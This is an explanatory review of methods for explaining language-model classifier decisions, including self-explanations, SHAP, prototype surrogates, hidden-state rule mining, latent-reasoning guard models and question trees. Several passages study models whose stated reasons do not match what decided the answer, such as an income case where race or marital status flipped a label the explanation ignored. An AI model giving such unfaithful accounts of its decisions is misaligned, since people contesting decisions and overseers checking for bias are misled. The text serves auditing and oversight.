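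To test whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same label. The original explanations produced gains of 30.2% to 35.9%, compared with 28.0% to 33.2% for the substitutes. A model's own explanation was better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, and the researchers conclude that models do have some of this knowledge.

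By the same figures, an outsider's explanations gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. The remaining tenth needn't come from a model inspecting its own decision. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, Sonnet that her pay was low. When the new case had a longer-serving employee with more education, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't, as their explanations suggested. But a model that generally associates short service with leaving would use that association both when it decides and when it explains its decision, even if it kept no trace of how it decided.

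An explanation can predict a classifier's decisions accurately without identifying their cause. Suppose the advice centre whose template Ben used also puts its stamp on every letter. An explanation based on the stamp would predict the fund's refusals very well, because the stamp and the template always appear together. But if Ben removed the stamp and kept the template, the classifier would still refuse him. Rudin made the same objection to ProPublica's model of COMPAS.

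Separating the effect of the stamp from that of the template requires changing one without the other. Mayne and colleagues avoid artificial edits of this kind because changing a single feature can produce impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Using real records keeps the cases plausible, but features in those records often vary together.

In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict from 1994 census data whether a woman earned more than $50,000. She was White, had never married and worked full-time as an executive manager in the private sector. Sonnet answered yes and called her occupation the dominant factor. Its explanation also discussed her education, her age and the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. The second case was a Black, divorced woman who was otherwise the same. Predictors who had read the explanation expected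 another yes because the occupation hadn't changed, but Sonnet answered no.

The explanation clearly omitted something that affected the answer. But race and marital status changed together, so the example can't show whether one of them or the combination reversed the answer. Two more runs, each changing only one of them, would have helped settle this. Repeating the original question would also have shown whether Sonnet's answer was stable.

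Across the whole income dataset, misleading explanations were about as common when race changed as when it didn't, but at least 40% more common when the level of education changed. The researchers infer that most failures occur because it is hard to describe how relevant features combine, not because the model conceals social bias. That inference is reasonable for the average case, but it doesn't rule out concealed racial bias. If race changes the model's answer only rarely, explanations that never mention race will usually predict the answer correctly, and the few people affected will barely alter the average.

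One of the car dilemmas isolates the cause better. A car carrying four men could continue into a barrier, killing them, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing illegally. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both argued that a car should not swerve into people. When the researchers swapped the sexes, both models chose to swerve. Nothing else had changed, so unless the answers varied at random, the stated principle can't have decided the case.

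### Asking what would have changed the answer

A refused applicant often wants to know what would have to be different to get another decision. A model can answer by rewriting the input so that its label would change. Researchers call this rewrite a counterfactual self-explanation, and anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model on the new version.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and how pairs of sentences were logically related. Each model then had to explain its label by editing the text as little as possible to change that label. The researchers counted the explanation as faithful if the model gave the edited text a different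 label.

The share of edits that worked rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, or some 70 points, so the trend has little room to continue. Larger models were also more likely to edit the words that people had marked as evidence for the label.

Asking the models to name the key reasons for a label before editing those parts of the text made their explanations less faithful. The edits became smaller and overlapped more with the words that people had marked, so someone comparing the explanations by eye would probably have preferred them, but they changed the label less often. Kalyvas and colleagues suggest that the prompt pushed the models towards words that look like evidence, whether or not those words had determined the label.

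An edit that changes a model's label can still be a poor explanation of the original label. Replacing "dreadful" with "wonderful" will change how most models label a review, whatever first made them label it negative. An earlier experiment used tables of numbers, which make it possible to measure how much larger an edit is than it needs to be. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, gave seven models simple profiles, such as a person's age and education, and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. They ran each model on every possible profile to map its decision boundary, the line between the profiles it labels yes and those it labels no.

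When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the label, 97% of the models' suggestions worked on the income data, but the suggestions were often extreme. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 gave the largest available value for every feature in 46% of cases (four floors, four bathrooms, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet). When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would reverse the label, only 36% of the suggestions on the income data worked. Across all models and datasets, the models found the smallest change 15% of the time.

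The researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one of the models, and 91% of its failed suggestions failed under every wording, so random variation doesn't explain the failures.

Either kind of answer could harm Ana. If she were told, correctly, that she would have been paid with an income of zero, she still wouldn't know where the limit is. If she were told that $2,500 would have been low enough when the classifier's real limit was $2,000, she might appeal with evidence of an income that was still too high. The fund can avoid both problems by running her application through the classifier at several incomes instead of asking the model to guess.

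The 2025 study found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, which seems to contradict the effect of size that Kalyvas and colleagues report. The tasks differ, since changing one word can move a film review far across the boundary. The range of models also differs, as the smallest in the 2025 study had 27 billion parameters, so the study would have missed any improvement among smaller ones. The study of 18 models also found that size helps only up to a modest level.

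### Rationales with invented details

A rationale can also be wrong about the input. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, examined models that judge whether an image with text is harmful and explain why. They split each rationale into single claims about the image, such as "a man is holding a flag", and had a model check each claim against the image. The score is the share of claims that the image supports.

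When Qwen2.5-VL-7B reasoned before giving its verdict, the image supported 73% to 81% of its claims, depending on the dataset. The 32-billion-parameter version scored slightly lower on all four datasets. These figures are approximate because the model that checked the claims will have made some mistakes.

More accurate labels didn't bring better descriptions. On one dataset, Thyme, a method that lets the model inspect the image with tools, raised accuracy from 66.4% to 78.9%, but the share of supported claims fell from 73.3% to 71.4%. The models also misinterpreted images that they had described correctly. They were generally more likely to read a harmful meaning into a harmless image than to overlook a harmful one, and the first error is worse for someone whose post a platform has removed.

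These scores measure whether a rationale is true of the image, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a model mistakes an umbrella for a rifle and flags the picture for that reason, "the man is holding a rifle" is false but faithful. So is "Your current income is $2,600" in Ana's case, because the classifier refused her based on that incorrect figure. A reason like this is the most useful kind for someone who wants to contest a decision, because they can disprove it and the decision depends on it. A rationale with no false claims could be useless to them if the model decided on other grounds.

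Wang and colleagues reduced the invented details by rewarding a model during training for using image tools only when the tools made its rationale more accurate. This makes the description more reliable, but the model still may not base its verdict on it.

### Objections to the tests

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, question whether the usual tests can measure faithfulness in language models. In most of these tests, researchers edit the input and attribute any change in the label to the edit. But a language model may give different answers to the same input, and its answer may change because of a comma or a capital letter, much as the models' answers in Du and colleagues' tests changed when the options were relabelled. A researcher who deletes a sentence from an application could mistake this instability for the effect of the sentence.

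An unchanged label is ambiguous too. A model may still call a review negative after researchers remove every negative word, because it relies on what it learned in training. Heavily edited text can also look so unnatural that the model refuses to answer.

Some of these problems have practical remedies. A researcher can run the original application many times, including with trivial edits, to measure how often the label changes when the suspect sentence is left in. If the label changes in 6% of those runs and in 40% of runs without the sentence, the sentence very probably matters. Mayne and colleagues made a similar check in their study of 18 models. They calculated that even an observer who knew Qwen3-32B's usual answer to every question could have achieved a gain of only 77.8%, because the model was inconsistent. The gain from its explanations was 35.6%, so most of the shortfall from 100%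 had another cause.

The paper also argues that a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, without access to the process behind its decision. Models' own explanations have a small advantage over outsiders', which is some evidence that models don't completely lack self-knowledge, but this evidence is weak if shared associations can account for the advantage. The paper further argues that asking for an explanation can change the decision, which is a serious problem for label-only classifiers. If the fund refuses Ben with a bare label and then asks the model for the label and its reasons together, the second run may reach a different verdict, or the same verdict on different grounds. Its explanation would then describe a decision that the fund never sent him.

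Herrewijnen and colleagues would rather judge explanations by whether they help people make good decisions. They propose treating a model's reasons as arguments for a human to evaluate, but warn that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. These two positions are in tension, and which matters more depends on the reader's task. A doctor who asks a model for the evidence for and against a diagnosis can check that evidence against the patient's records, and doesn't need to know what caused the model's answer. Ben does need to know what caused his classifier's decision, because if it is responding to his template, writing better papers won't change the label. A later section covers how well people evaluate such arguments.

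## Methods that recover reasons from a label-only classifier

An operator can look for the cause of a decision without having the model generate an explanation. Some methods rerun the classifier on altered inputs, others fit a simpler model to its labels, and a few examine its hidden states. Most of them don't change the classifier, so the rent fund could keep a fast label-only model and investigate only the refusals that people challenge.

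### Dividing a score among the inputs

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) gives each part of an input a share of the result, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members.

Suppose Dana applies to the fund with an out-of-date payslip, like Ana's, and a letter based on the same template as Ben's. The fund runs the classifier four times, swapping in a typical payslip, a typical letter, or both:

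| Payslip | Letter | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 20% |
| Dana's | Typical | 60% |
| Typical | Dana's | 40% |
| Dana's | Dana's | 90% |

If the fund starts from typical documents and swaps in Dana's payslip first, the payslip adds 40 percentage points and the letter then adds 30. If it swaps in the letter first, the letter adds 20 points and the payslip then adds 50. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives the payslip 45 points and the letter 25. Together they account for the whole rise from 20% to 90%.

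The rule works for any number of features. Let $v(S)$ be the classifier's output when it receives the person's real values for the features in the set $S$ and typical values for the rest. With $n$ features, the SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(S_{\pi,i}\cup\{i\}) - v(S_{\pi,i})\big]$$

where $\pi$ runs over all $n!$ possible orders, and $S_{\pi,i}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in that order.

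This averaging helps with the problem that the German court solved by grouping similar items. SHAP would attribute 5 of the 15 lost points to each of the three late payments in that example. It could also give American lenders the separate points they need to name the main reasons for a refusal. The lenders could take their typical values from people who only just qualified.

SHAP's result depends heavily on which values are chosen as typical. If the typical letter in the fund's files also came from the template, swapping it for Dana's would change nothing, and SHAP would attribute none of the refusal to her letter. The fund also has to choose the features, and it would miss the template if it entered only her income and dates.

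Twenty features have more than two quintillion possible orders, so researchers sample a few. One recent study of loans used four orders and five typical profiles, which took about 440 model calls per application. At the prices in the CV study, those calls would cost about 6 cents with Jev and $4.10 with GPT-6.1 Sol. An operator could easily afford that for an appeal, though not for every decision.

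### Models' own accounts compared with SHAP

That loan study was part of a wider test in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025). Four small open models estimated whether Polish companies would go bankrupt, whether borrowers would repay their loans, and whether finance workers in Hong Kong would let their licences expire. For each numerical feature, the researchers used SHAP to work out whether higher values tended to raise the model's estimate, lower it, or make little difference. They then gave the model the feature's name and asked what effect the feature would have.

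The table shows how often the answer agreed with SHAP, averaged over the three datasets. Random guessing among the three answers would agree 33% of the time.

| Model | Answer only | Answer with a brief explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Explaining the answer improved agreement for every model, but not by much. There were only 47 features, and Gemma's score rose because it got four more of them right.

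AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models answered from the feature names, since a word like "profit" sounds favourable whatever the model does with the number. That is plausible, but the wording of the question could have produced the same result, because the researchers asked what impact the feature would have on the classification task, not how the model itself used it. A model could correctly answer that heavy debts make bankruptcy more likely and still respond to debt differently when it classifies a company. The models also performed poorly, with an average chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one of between 0.53 and 0.64, so there may have been little consistent behaviour for them to describe.

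*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, examined a similar question about loans from LendingClub, an American lending platform. It compared three models' accounts with SHAP values for only two features, so its results show what can go wrong but not how often. In all three models' accounts, a higher ratio of debt to income made repayment less likely. The SHAP values for Llama and Qwen agreed, but those for Gemma showed that high ratios raised its estimate that the borrower would repay. A lender that passed on Gemma's account could have told a rejected applicant that their debts counted against them when the debts had helped.

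### A large contribution may not be a mistake

In the loan study, SHAP also showed that higher interest rates lowered the language models' estimates of repayment but raised those of LightGBM, a conventional model that combines many decision trees. Lower estimates are what one might expect, because lenders charge risky borrowers more. The LightGBM result is probably not an error, though it looks like one. LightGBM was the most accurate model in the study, scoring 0.73 on the ranking measure compared with 0.67 for the best language model. It also received each loan's risk grade, which already reflects much of what the interest rate does, and it may have used the rate to correct the grade.

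For a simpler example, suppose the rent fund's classifier estimates income from bank statements. Deposits include money that tenants move from their own savings, so the classifier correctly subtracts those transfers. Ed has $2,700 in deposits, of which $1,000 came from his savings, so his income is $1,700. A typical applicant has the same income, but from $1,900 in deposits minus $200 in transfers. Compared with that applicant, SHAP gives Ed's deposits +$800 and his transfers −$800.

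The subtraction makes the estimate right, but a reviewer who sees the second figure might conclude that the classifier favours people who move money between accounts. Statisticians call a variable like transfers a suppressor. It may have no connection with the outcome, but it improves a prediction by removing irrelevant variation from another variable. A badly built classifier that really did favour people for moving money between accounts could give their transfers the same SHAP value as Ed's.

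Feature attribution alone therefore can't establish that a decision was wrong. Someone also needs to know the true facts and what the rules require. The 45 points for Dana's payslip show her where to look, and she can then point out that the payslip is from the wrong month.

### Stand-ins built from example sentences

SHAP needs a list of features, which a letter doesn't have. Researchers can treat each word as a feature, but a long list of scored words is hard to read. *Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) instead presents ProtoSurE, a simpler model that learns to imitate a classifier by comparing sentences with examples.

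ProtoSurE splits a text into sentences and converts each one into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, giving more weight to the words that most influenced the original classifier. It then measures how similar each sentence is to a set of prototypes, which start out as the centres of clusters of similar sentences in sample texts. People can understand a prototype by reading the real sentence closest to it. Each prototype has a weight for each label. To score a label, ProtoSurE multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight for that label and adds up the results over the whole text.

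The paper illustrates this with a positive hotel review. A sentence about a spotless room has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness. That prototype has a weight of 0.95 for "positive", so the sentence adds 0.92 × 0.95 = 0.87 to the positive total. Sentences about the service and the breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45. The positive total is 2.02, compared with 0.45 for "negative".

This approach could help Ben more than SHAP would, because nobody has to suspect the template beforehand. Many refused applications share the template's sentences, which would probably form a cluster. A fund official who saw one of those sentences listed as a strong reason for refusal would know something was wrong.

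ProtoSurE can learn from as few as 128 texts and needs only the classifier's labels for them, not the correct ones. Its labels matched those of the original models 89.6% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 98.6% for one model on hotel reviews to 70.2% for another that sorted encyclopedia entries by topic.

Wei and colleagues also deleted the sentence that ProtoSurE ranked as most important and ran the original classifier again. ProtoSurE did better on this test than the established methods they compared it with, but the label changed in only 18.6% of cases. This may be because long reviews make the same point several times. Someone who wants to appeal would still need to know which sentences to change together.

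### Describing a classifier's behaviour in general

A stand-in can also summarise how a classifier behaves over many texts. *Interpretability of LLM Classifiers via the Rational Inattention Theory* (Zhao and Abdi, 2026) borrows a theory from economics in which a person making a choice with limited attention gathers information only while the expected reward exceeds the cost. The cost of each unit of information is a number, $\lambda$, and a higher $\lambda$ leads to less careful decisions.

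In one study, researchers asked four commercial models to label 400 comments, half of them hateful. They repeated the test at eleven levels of distortion, from none of the words to all of them, altering letters as people do to evade moderation. GPT-5.2 missed 11% of hateful comments when the text was intact and 79% when every word was a target for distortion. The share of harmless comments it flagged fell from 12% to 2%. An operator can conclude that scrambled spelling mostly causes missed hate speech and seldom causes false alarms.

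Fitting the theory to the results gave a $\lambda$ of 0.559 for GPT-3.5, 0.625 for GPT-5.2, 0.68 for Gemini-2.5 and 0.85 for Gemini-2.0. These numbers add less than they seem to. For undistorted text, with the reward set at 1, the model's formula for the share of correct labels reduces to

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{1+e^{1/\lambda}}$$

so $\lambda$ is largely accuracy on a different scale. For GPT-5.2 the formula gives 83%, while the model actually got 88.5% of the intact comments right. The theory may still help an operator predict how a classifier will cope with more distortion. It gives no reason for any single label, so it can't help a person whose comment a platform has removed.

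### Reading a rule from hidden states

SHAP and ProtoSurE start from the words in the input. J-Miner, which Gao and colleagues released in August 2026, starts from the classifier's hidden states and works in four steps:

1. At each word of a text, and in each of several layers, a tool called the Jacobian lens converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. J-Miner keeps the three tokens with the highest scores and discards any that name the task or its labels, such as "spam".
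2. J-Miner records which of these words came up anywhere in each text. It ranks them by how much more often they come up with one of the classifier's labels than with the other, and keeps the top 16.
3. It fits a rule that predicts the classifier's label from these words. In the main version, each word that comes up adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, and the total decides the label.
4. It applies the finished rule to new texts and counts how often the rule and the classifier give the same label.

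One of the test texts was "the 1st twilight is soooo bad". The lens produced "amazing" at the word "soooo", and also "bad" and "worse". "Amazing" counted towards a positive label, but the other two outweighed it, so the rule gave the same negative label as the classifier. Neither "amazing" nor "worse" is in the text. On average, only about a tenth of the words it produced were in the text. A rule made from 16 words that were in the texts matched the classifier only 71.7% of the time.

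The researchers tested J-Miner on six tasks and trained a separate small classifier for each. The table also shows how often someone would match the classifier by always giving its more common label.

| Task | More common label | One word | Sixteen words | Classifier's errors that the rule repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam in text messages | 50.0% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 3 of 6 |
| Formal or informal writing | 51.5% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 24 of 31 |
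| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 62 of 87 |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 21 of 33 |
| Positive or negative tweets | 56.2% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 39 of 57 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 37 of 67 |
| Average or total | 53.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 186 of 281 |

Sarcasm depends on how words combine, which is probably why a list of separate words captures it worst. Many decisions about benefits or job applications also depend on how words combine, more than spam detection does.

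To test whether the words affected the classifier's output, Gao and colleagues took the word with the most points in each text and deleted the parts of the text where the lens had found it. In one toxic comment, the lens had found "hate" at "dark" and "shameless". Deleting those two words changed the label to non-toxic, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Across the six tasks, the classifier's score moved in the direction the rule predicted after 61% of these deletions and 48% of random ones. This is evidence that the rule picks out influential parts of a text, though its prediction failed after 39% of the deletions.

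Because J-Miner needs the classifier's hidden states, a customer of a commercial service that returns only labels could not use it.

### What 88.8% means for someone who appeals

At 88.8% fidelity, the rule gives a different label from the classifier in about one in nine cases. If the rent fund had refused 900 people, a rule with the same fidelity would have labeled roughly 100 of them for payment, so it couldn't explain why they were refused.

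As Rudin objected, applicants can't tell whether the rule and the classifier agree on their application. The fund can, by running both on the application and comparing the labels. It could then give the rule's reasons only to applicants whose labels match, and find another explanation for the rest.

The other 800 people are harder to advise, because the rule's label may match the classifier's but be based on different factors. With only two labels, the rule and the classifier will sometimes agree by chance. A rule that followed the classifier in 78% of cases and picked either label with equal probability in the rest would also match it about 89% of the time.

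A further experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that a method can match a classifier's labels well while recovering its reasons poorly. They trained a small separate model to predict, from the text alone, which 16 words the lens would find, and applied the same rule to its predictions. One version of this model raised fidelity to 93.3%, although it predicted all 16 words correctly for only 17.1% of texts. Another version predicted the words better but had a fidelity of 91.1%, so an operator who chose between the two by fidelity would have picked the one that described the classifier's hidden states less accurately.

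The rule is less reliable for people with good grounds for appeal, those whom the classifier got wrong. It repeated 66.2% of the classifier's errors and missed about a third. The researchers also refitted the points to the correct labels, using the same 16 words. The refitted rule still repeated 63.7% of the errors, so fitting the points to the classifier's labels had added only seven repeated errors. The shared errors may come from misleading signals in the hidden states, which would be useful to know about, or from texts that would mislead almost any simple rule. Difficult texts probably account for many of them, because the rule made from words in the texts repeated 50.9% of the errors without using hidden states.

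Disagreement between J-Miner's rule and the classifier can at least show which decisions should be rechecked. By the study's figures, the classifier was wrong in about 24% of the cases where the rule disagreed with it, and in about 6% of the cases where they agreed. The rent fund could have an official review every application that the classifier refused but its rule would have paid. However, this use of the rule doesn't depend on its reasons being true, and any reasonably good second classifier might serve the same purpose.

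### Guard models that reason without writing

Some developers train guard models to take extra steps in their hidden states, aiming for the accuracy of written reasoning without the delay. An operator has to replace its existing classifier to use such a model.

In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) built CoLaGuard from GuardReasoner's training examples. They first trained a model to write out its reasoning, then replaced the written steps with internal ones in stages. In each internal step, the model combines its latest hidden state with a blend of the tokens it was most likely to write next, and uses the result as its next input instead of writing anything. After six such steps, it gives the label.

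CoLaGuard's average F1 was 83.78, almost identical to the 83.77 of a GuardReasoner model of the same size, and it took 0.34 seconds per query compared with GuardReasoner's 4.4. When the researchers removed all six internal steps, F1 fell to 80.92. The steps contribute to this model's labels, but the result doesn't show that a guard needs them, because CoLaGuard had learned to rely on them. A model trained to answer immediately might have scored higher than 80.92.

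Users cannot read CoLaGuard's internal reasoning steps. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have learned biases from the written reasoning in its training data, and that these could be harder to detect when the reasoning is internal. They also call for more experiments on how each step affects the decision.

### Reconstructing reasoning on request

LR-Guard is meant to keep the speed of a label-only classifier while recovering the written reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, October 2026) describes the method. The same team developed ARBITER, a guard that writes a case for each side before it decides. LR-Guard adds 32 special tokens after each message: eight for the case that the message is safe, eight for the case that it is unsafe, and sixteen for the comparison. The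 model processes all 32 in one pass. During training, it learned to make its hidden states at these tokens resemble ARBITER's hidden states while ARBITER wrote the corresponding text.

LR-Guard returns a label with a list of the unsafe phrases. If someone asks for the reasoning, a separate add-on to the same model writes it after the decision. The add-on can't change the decision, so its text is a post-hoc explanation. LR-Guard takes 0.5 seconds without the written reasoning and 2.8 seconds with it, while ARBITER takes 9.8 seconds.

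LR-Guard's explanations closely resemble what ARBITER would have generated. Their average similarity was between 0.83 and 0.89, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. One person also compared 100 of them with ARBITER's explanations and found that all three parts kept their meaning in 72. In 85, the comparison of the two sides agreed with LR-Guard's label, so in the other 15 a user would read an argument that didn't support the decision. ARBITER's own text agreed with its labels at about the same rate.

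This resemblance is weak evidence about what caused LR-Guard's label. ARBITER is a different model, and its text may not describe even its own decisions. More importantly, the add-on can use the original message as well as the special tokens. After training on thousands of ARBITER's arguments, it might imitate them convincingly from the message alone. Islam and colleagues didn't test this. They could have deleted the special tokens, or replaced them with those from another message, before generating the text. If the text had stayed the same, it couldn't have been a report of what happened at those tokens.

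They did use a replacement of this kind to study the label, putting the hidden states at the special tokens from one message into another of similar length. The model's confidence in the correct label generally rose when both messages had the same correct label and fell when the labels differed. The special tokens therefore influence the decision, but they could do so simply by carrying a signal for "safe" or "unsafe", without containing anything like the arguments that the add-on generates.

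A much more convincing test would replace only the hidden states for the unsafe case and check whether the label and the written argument change in corresponding ways. If the argument switched from explosives to fraud but the label stayed the same, the argument would describe something in the model that hadn't determined its decision.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

J-Miner's lens produces single words, which can be hard to interpret. For example, a user may not understand why it produced "amazing" for a complaint about a film. Anthropic has trained its Claude model to translate the model's internal activity into readable text, using what it calls natural language autoencoders. Anthropic aims to detect unsafe behaviour and dishonest reasoning, but the same approach could in principle help an operator investigate a label.

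An autoencoder learns to compress something and then rebuild the original from the compressed version. If it compresses a classifier's hidden state into a sentence, a good reconstruction suggests that the sentence contains information about that state. But the classifier may not have used this information. For example, its hidden states might represent that Ben writes politely, even if politeness has no effect on the decision to refuse him.

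Sentences like these would be most useful for suggesting causes that nobody had considered. If a readout of Ben's application mentioned a standard letter from an advice centre, the fund could test whether the template was causing the refusals. It could put the same facts into a letter in Ben's own words, run the classifier several times on each version, and see whether the refusals stop.

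## Methods that build the decision from inspectable steps

An operator can avoid having to reconstruct the reasons for a label by splitting the decision into smaller questions, recording a language model's answers, and computing the label from those answers with a fixed rule. The model still reads the documents, but it no longer chooses the label directly.

### A benefit claim in four questions

The rent fund's two-question tree did not check that the applicant is a tenant and owes rent. If the fund adds those two checks, it can ask a language model four questions in order and refuse the application at the first "no".

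Farah applies on 10 September, and the fund refuses her with this record:

| Question | Answer | Evidence the model cites |
|---|---|---|
| Is Farah the tenant of the home? | Yes | Her name on the lease |
| Is any rent overdue? | Yes | The landlord's statement, showing $1,900 owed |
| Did she lose a job in the past six months? | No | Her employer's letter of 20 February |
| Is the household's monthly income below $2,000? | Not asked | None |

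The six months began on 10 March, so a job lost in February would fall outside that period. But the letter of 20 February only gave Farah notice, and its second paragraph gives her last day as 31 March. She disputes the third finding and points to that paragraph. An official changes the answer to "yes", and the fund goes on to the fourth question. Her papers show an income of $1,600, so the answer is "yes" again and the fund pays.

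Correcting the finding wasn't enough on its own to get Farah the payment. If her income had been $2,300, she would have won her dispute and then been refused again on a ground nobody had mentioned. The fund could prevent this by asking all four questions every time, which would take a few more model calls.

If the fund treated the day of notice as the day of the job loss, the model's answer would be right under the fund's rule, and Farah would have to contest the rule instead. The cited date would at least show her that the fund was using the day of notice.

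### Four answers, four chances of a mistake

Suppose the model answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and a mistake on one question makes a mistake on another no more or less likely. The chance that all four answers are correct is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81$$

or 81%. If the mistakes never coincided, the figure would be 80%. If they always coincided, perhaps because they all came from unreadable scans, it would be 95%.

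The mistakes mainly hurt people who qualify. A qualified applicant needs four correct answers, so if the model gets each answer right 95% of the time, about 19% of qualified applicants are wrongly refused. Someone who fails exactly one condition is wrongly paid only if the model gets that condition wrong and the other three right, which happens about 4% of the time ($0.05 \times 0.95^3$). To keep wrongful refusals down to 5%, the model would have to get each answer right about 98.7% of the time.

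A label-only classifier might do better than the tree on first decisions. If the classifier wrongly refused 10% of qualified applicants and none of them overturned the refusal, the tree would match it only once nearly half of the people the tree wrongly refused got their findings corrected. The case for the tree therefore depends on people using the record to correct errors.

Mistakes add up faster when each step determines the next question. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) trained Llama 3 8B to imitate a decision tree that reaches an outcome after seven comparisons. The model got each of the first four comparisons right at least 96% of the time, but it got the seventh right only 74.5% of the time, and its final label was no more accurate than that.

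### Where the questions come from

The rent fund can take its questions from its own rules. Many classifiers have only labeled examples and no written rules, so researchers have used language models to write the questions.

An early method, ICE-T, has a model write four questions related to the main one. Muric, Delay and Minton (2024) give an example from clinical trials in *Interpretable Cross-Examination Technique (ICE-T)*, where researchers need to know whether a patient speaks English. Medical records seldom state this, so the extra questions are about indirect evidence, such as whether the patient needed an interpreter. The model answers all five questions with "yes", "no" or "unknown", and a program converts these answers to 1, 0 and 0.5. A small conventional classifier, trained on labelled records, then uses the five numbers to choose a label.

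Across 17 tasks, most of them on medical records, GPT-4's average micro-F1 was 0.700 when it answered only the main question and 0.892 with ICE-T. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every text has one of two labels.

Much of this gain may come from the labelled examples rather than the extra questions. GPT-4 alone scored 0.233 on whether patients spoke English. Reversing its answers would have raised the score to 0.767, and a trained classifier can learn to do that. In a separate test with GPT-3.5, classifiers that used the answer to one randomly chosen question averaged 0.76, compared with 0.683 for the untrained approach. Three more questions raised the average to 0.80. The researchers also picked the best of several classifiers for each task by its score on the test data, so the main results look better than they would on new records.

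How readable ICE-T is depends on its final classifier. A small decision tree that uses five yes-or-no answers is easy to follow, but a random forest, which combines many trees, is much harder. The classifier may also use an answer in a way that readers wouldn't expect from the question's wording.

The Agentic Classification Tree (ACT) learns the questions and the tree together. Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, build it as follows:

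1. A language model answers a deliberately vague question about each training text: whether it belongs to "the positive class". Nobody tells the model what that class is. Its answers divide the texts into a "yes" group and a "no" group.
2. A program measures how mixed the true labels are in each group.
3. The model compares texts that landed in the right group with texts that didn't, up to 50 of each, and describes what distinguishes them.
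4. TextGrad, a tool that revises prompts in response to written criticism, uses the description to rewrite the question.
5. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the question that gave the least mixed groups. It then repeats the process within each group, usually to a depth of three or four questions.

Each branch ends in the label that was most common among the training texts that reached it. The measure in the second step is Gini impurity. If $p_k$ is the share of a group with label $k$, then

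$$G = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

A group in which every text has the same label scores 0, and an even mix of two labels scores 0.5. Suppose 50 of 100 patients have tuberculosis. A question about coughing blood puts 60 patients in the "yes" group, 45 of whom have the disease, and 40 in the "no" group, 5 of whom have it. The groups score 0.375 and about 0.22. The question therefore lowers the score from 0.5 to an average of about 0.31, weighted by group size.

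The researchers compared ACT with six other methods on five tasks. Three rely on prompting: plain chain of thought, DSPy (which adds automatically selected worked examples), and TextGrad alone. The others are a decision tree based on word frequencies, a tree based on concepts that a language model tags in each text, and RuleFit (which learns if-then rules from word frequencies). The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over four small language models for the methods that use one.

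| Task | Chain of thought | DSPy | TextGrad | Word tree | Concept tree | RuleFit | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis from symptoms | 62.3 | 65.1 | 64.4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 80.2 | 72.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 73.0 | 97.0 | 99.0 |
| Attempts to bypass an AI's safety rules | 84.5 | 90.4 | 91.4 | 92.8 | 75.1 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Bank customers about to leave | 49.8 | 54.1 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 55.8 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
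| Film reviews | 94.1 | 95.2 | 94.7 | 66.8 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 95.1 |

Over the five tasks, ACT averages 4.7 points higher than DSPy, the best of the prompting methods. The comparison slightly favors ACT, because the table gives the better of its two settings for each task. RuleFit, which uses no language model, beat ACT on two tasks, although ACT did better on both when it ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, the strongest of the four models tested. RuleFit's rules are harder to read because they consist of conditions such as "nasal ≤ 0.238", where the number reflects how often the word appears.

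The questions ACT learns can be bad rules, but people can read them before relying on them. If past refusals often involved the advice centre's template, ACT might learn a question about whether a letter follows a standard template. An official who saw that question in the tree could remove it before it cost Ben his rent. A doctor could review ACT's tuberculosis questions in a few minutes. They covered five symptoms that medical sources list, missed four others, including chest pain, and added two that the sources don't list.

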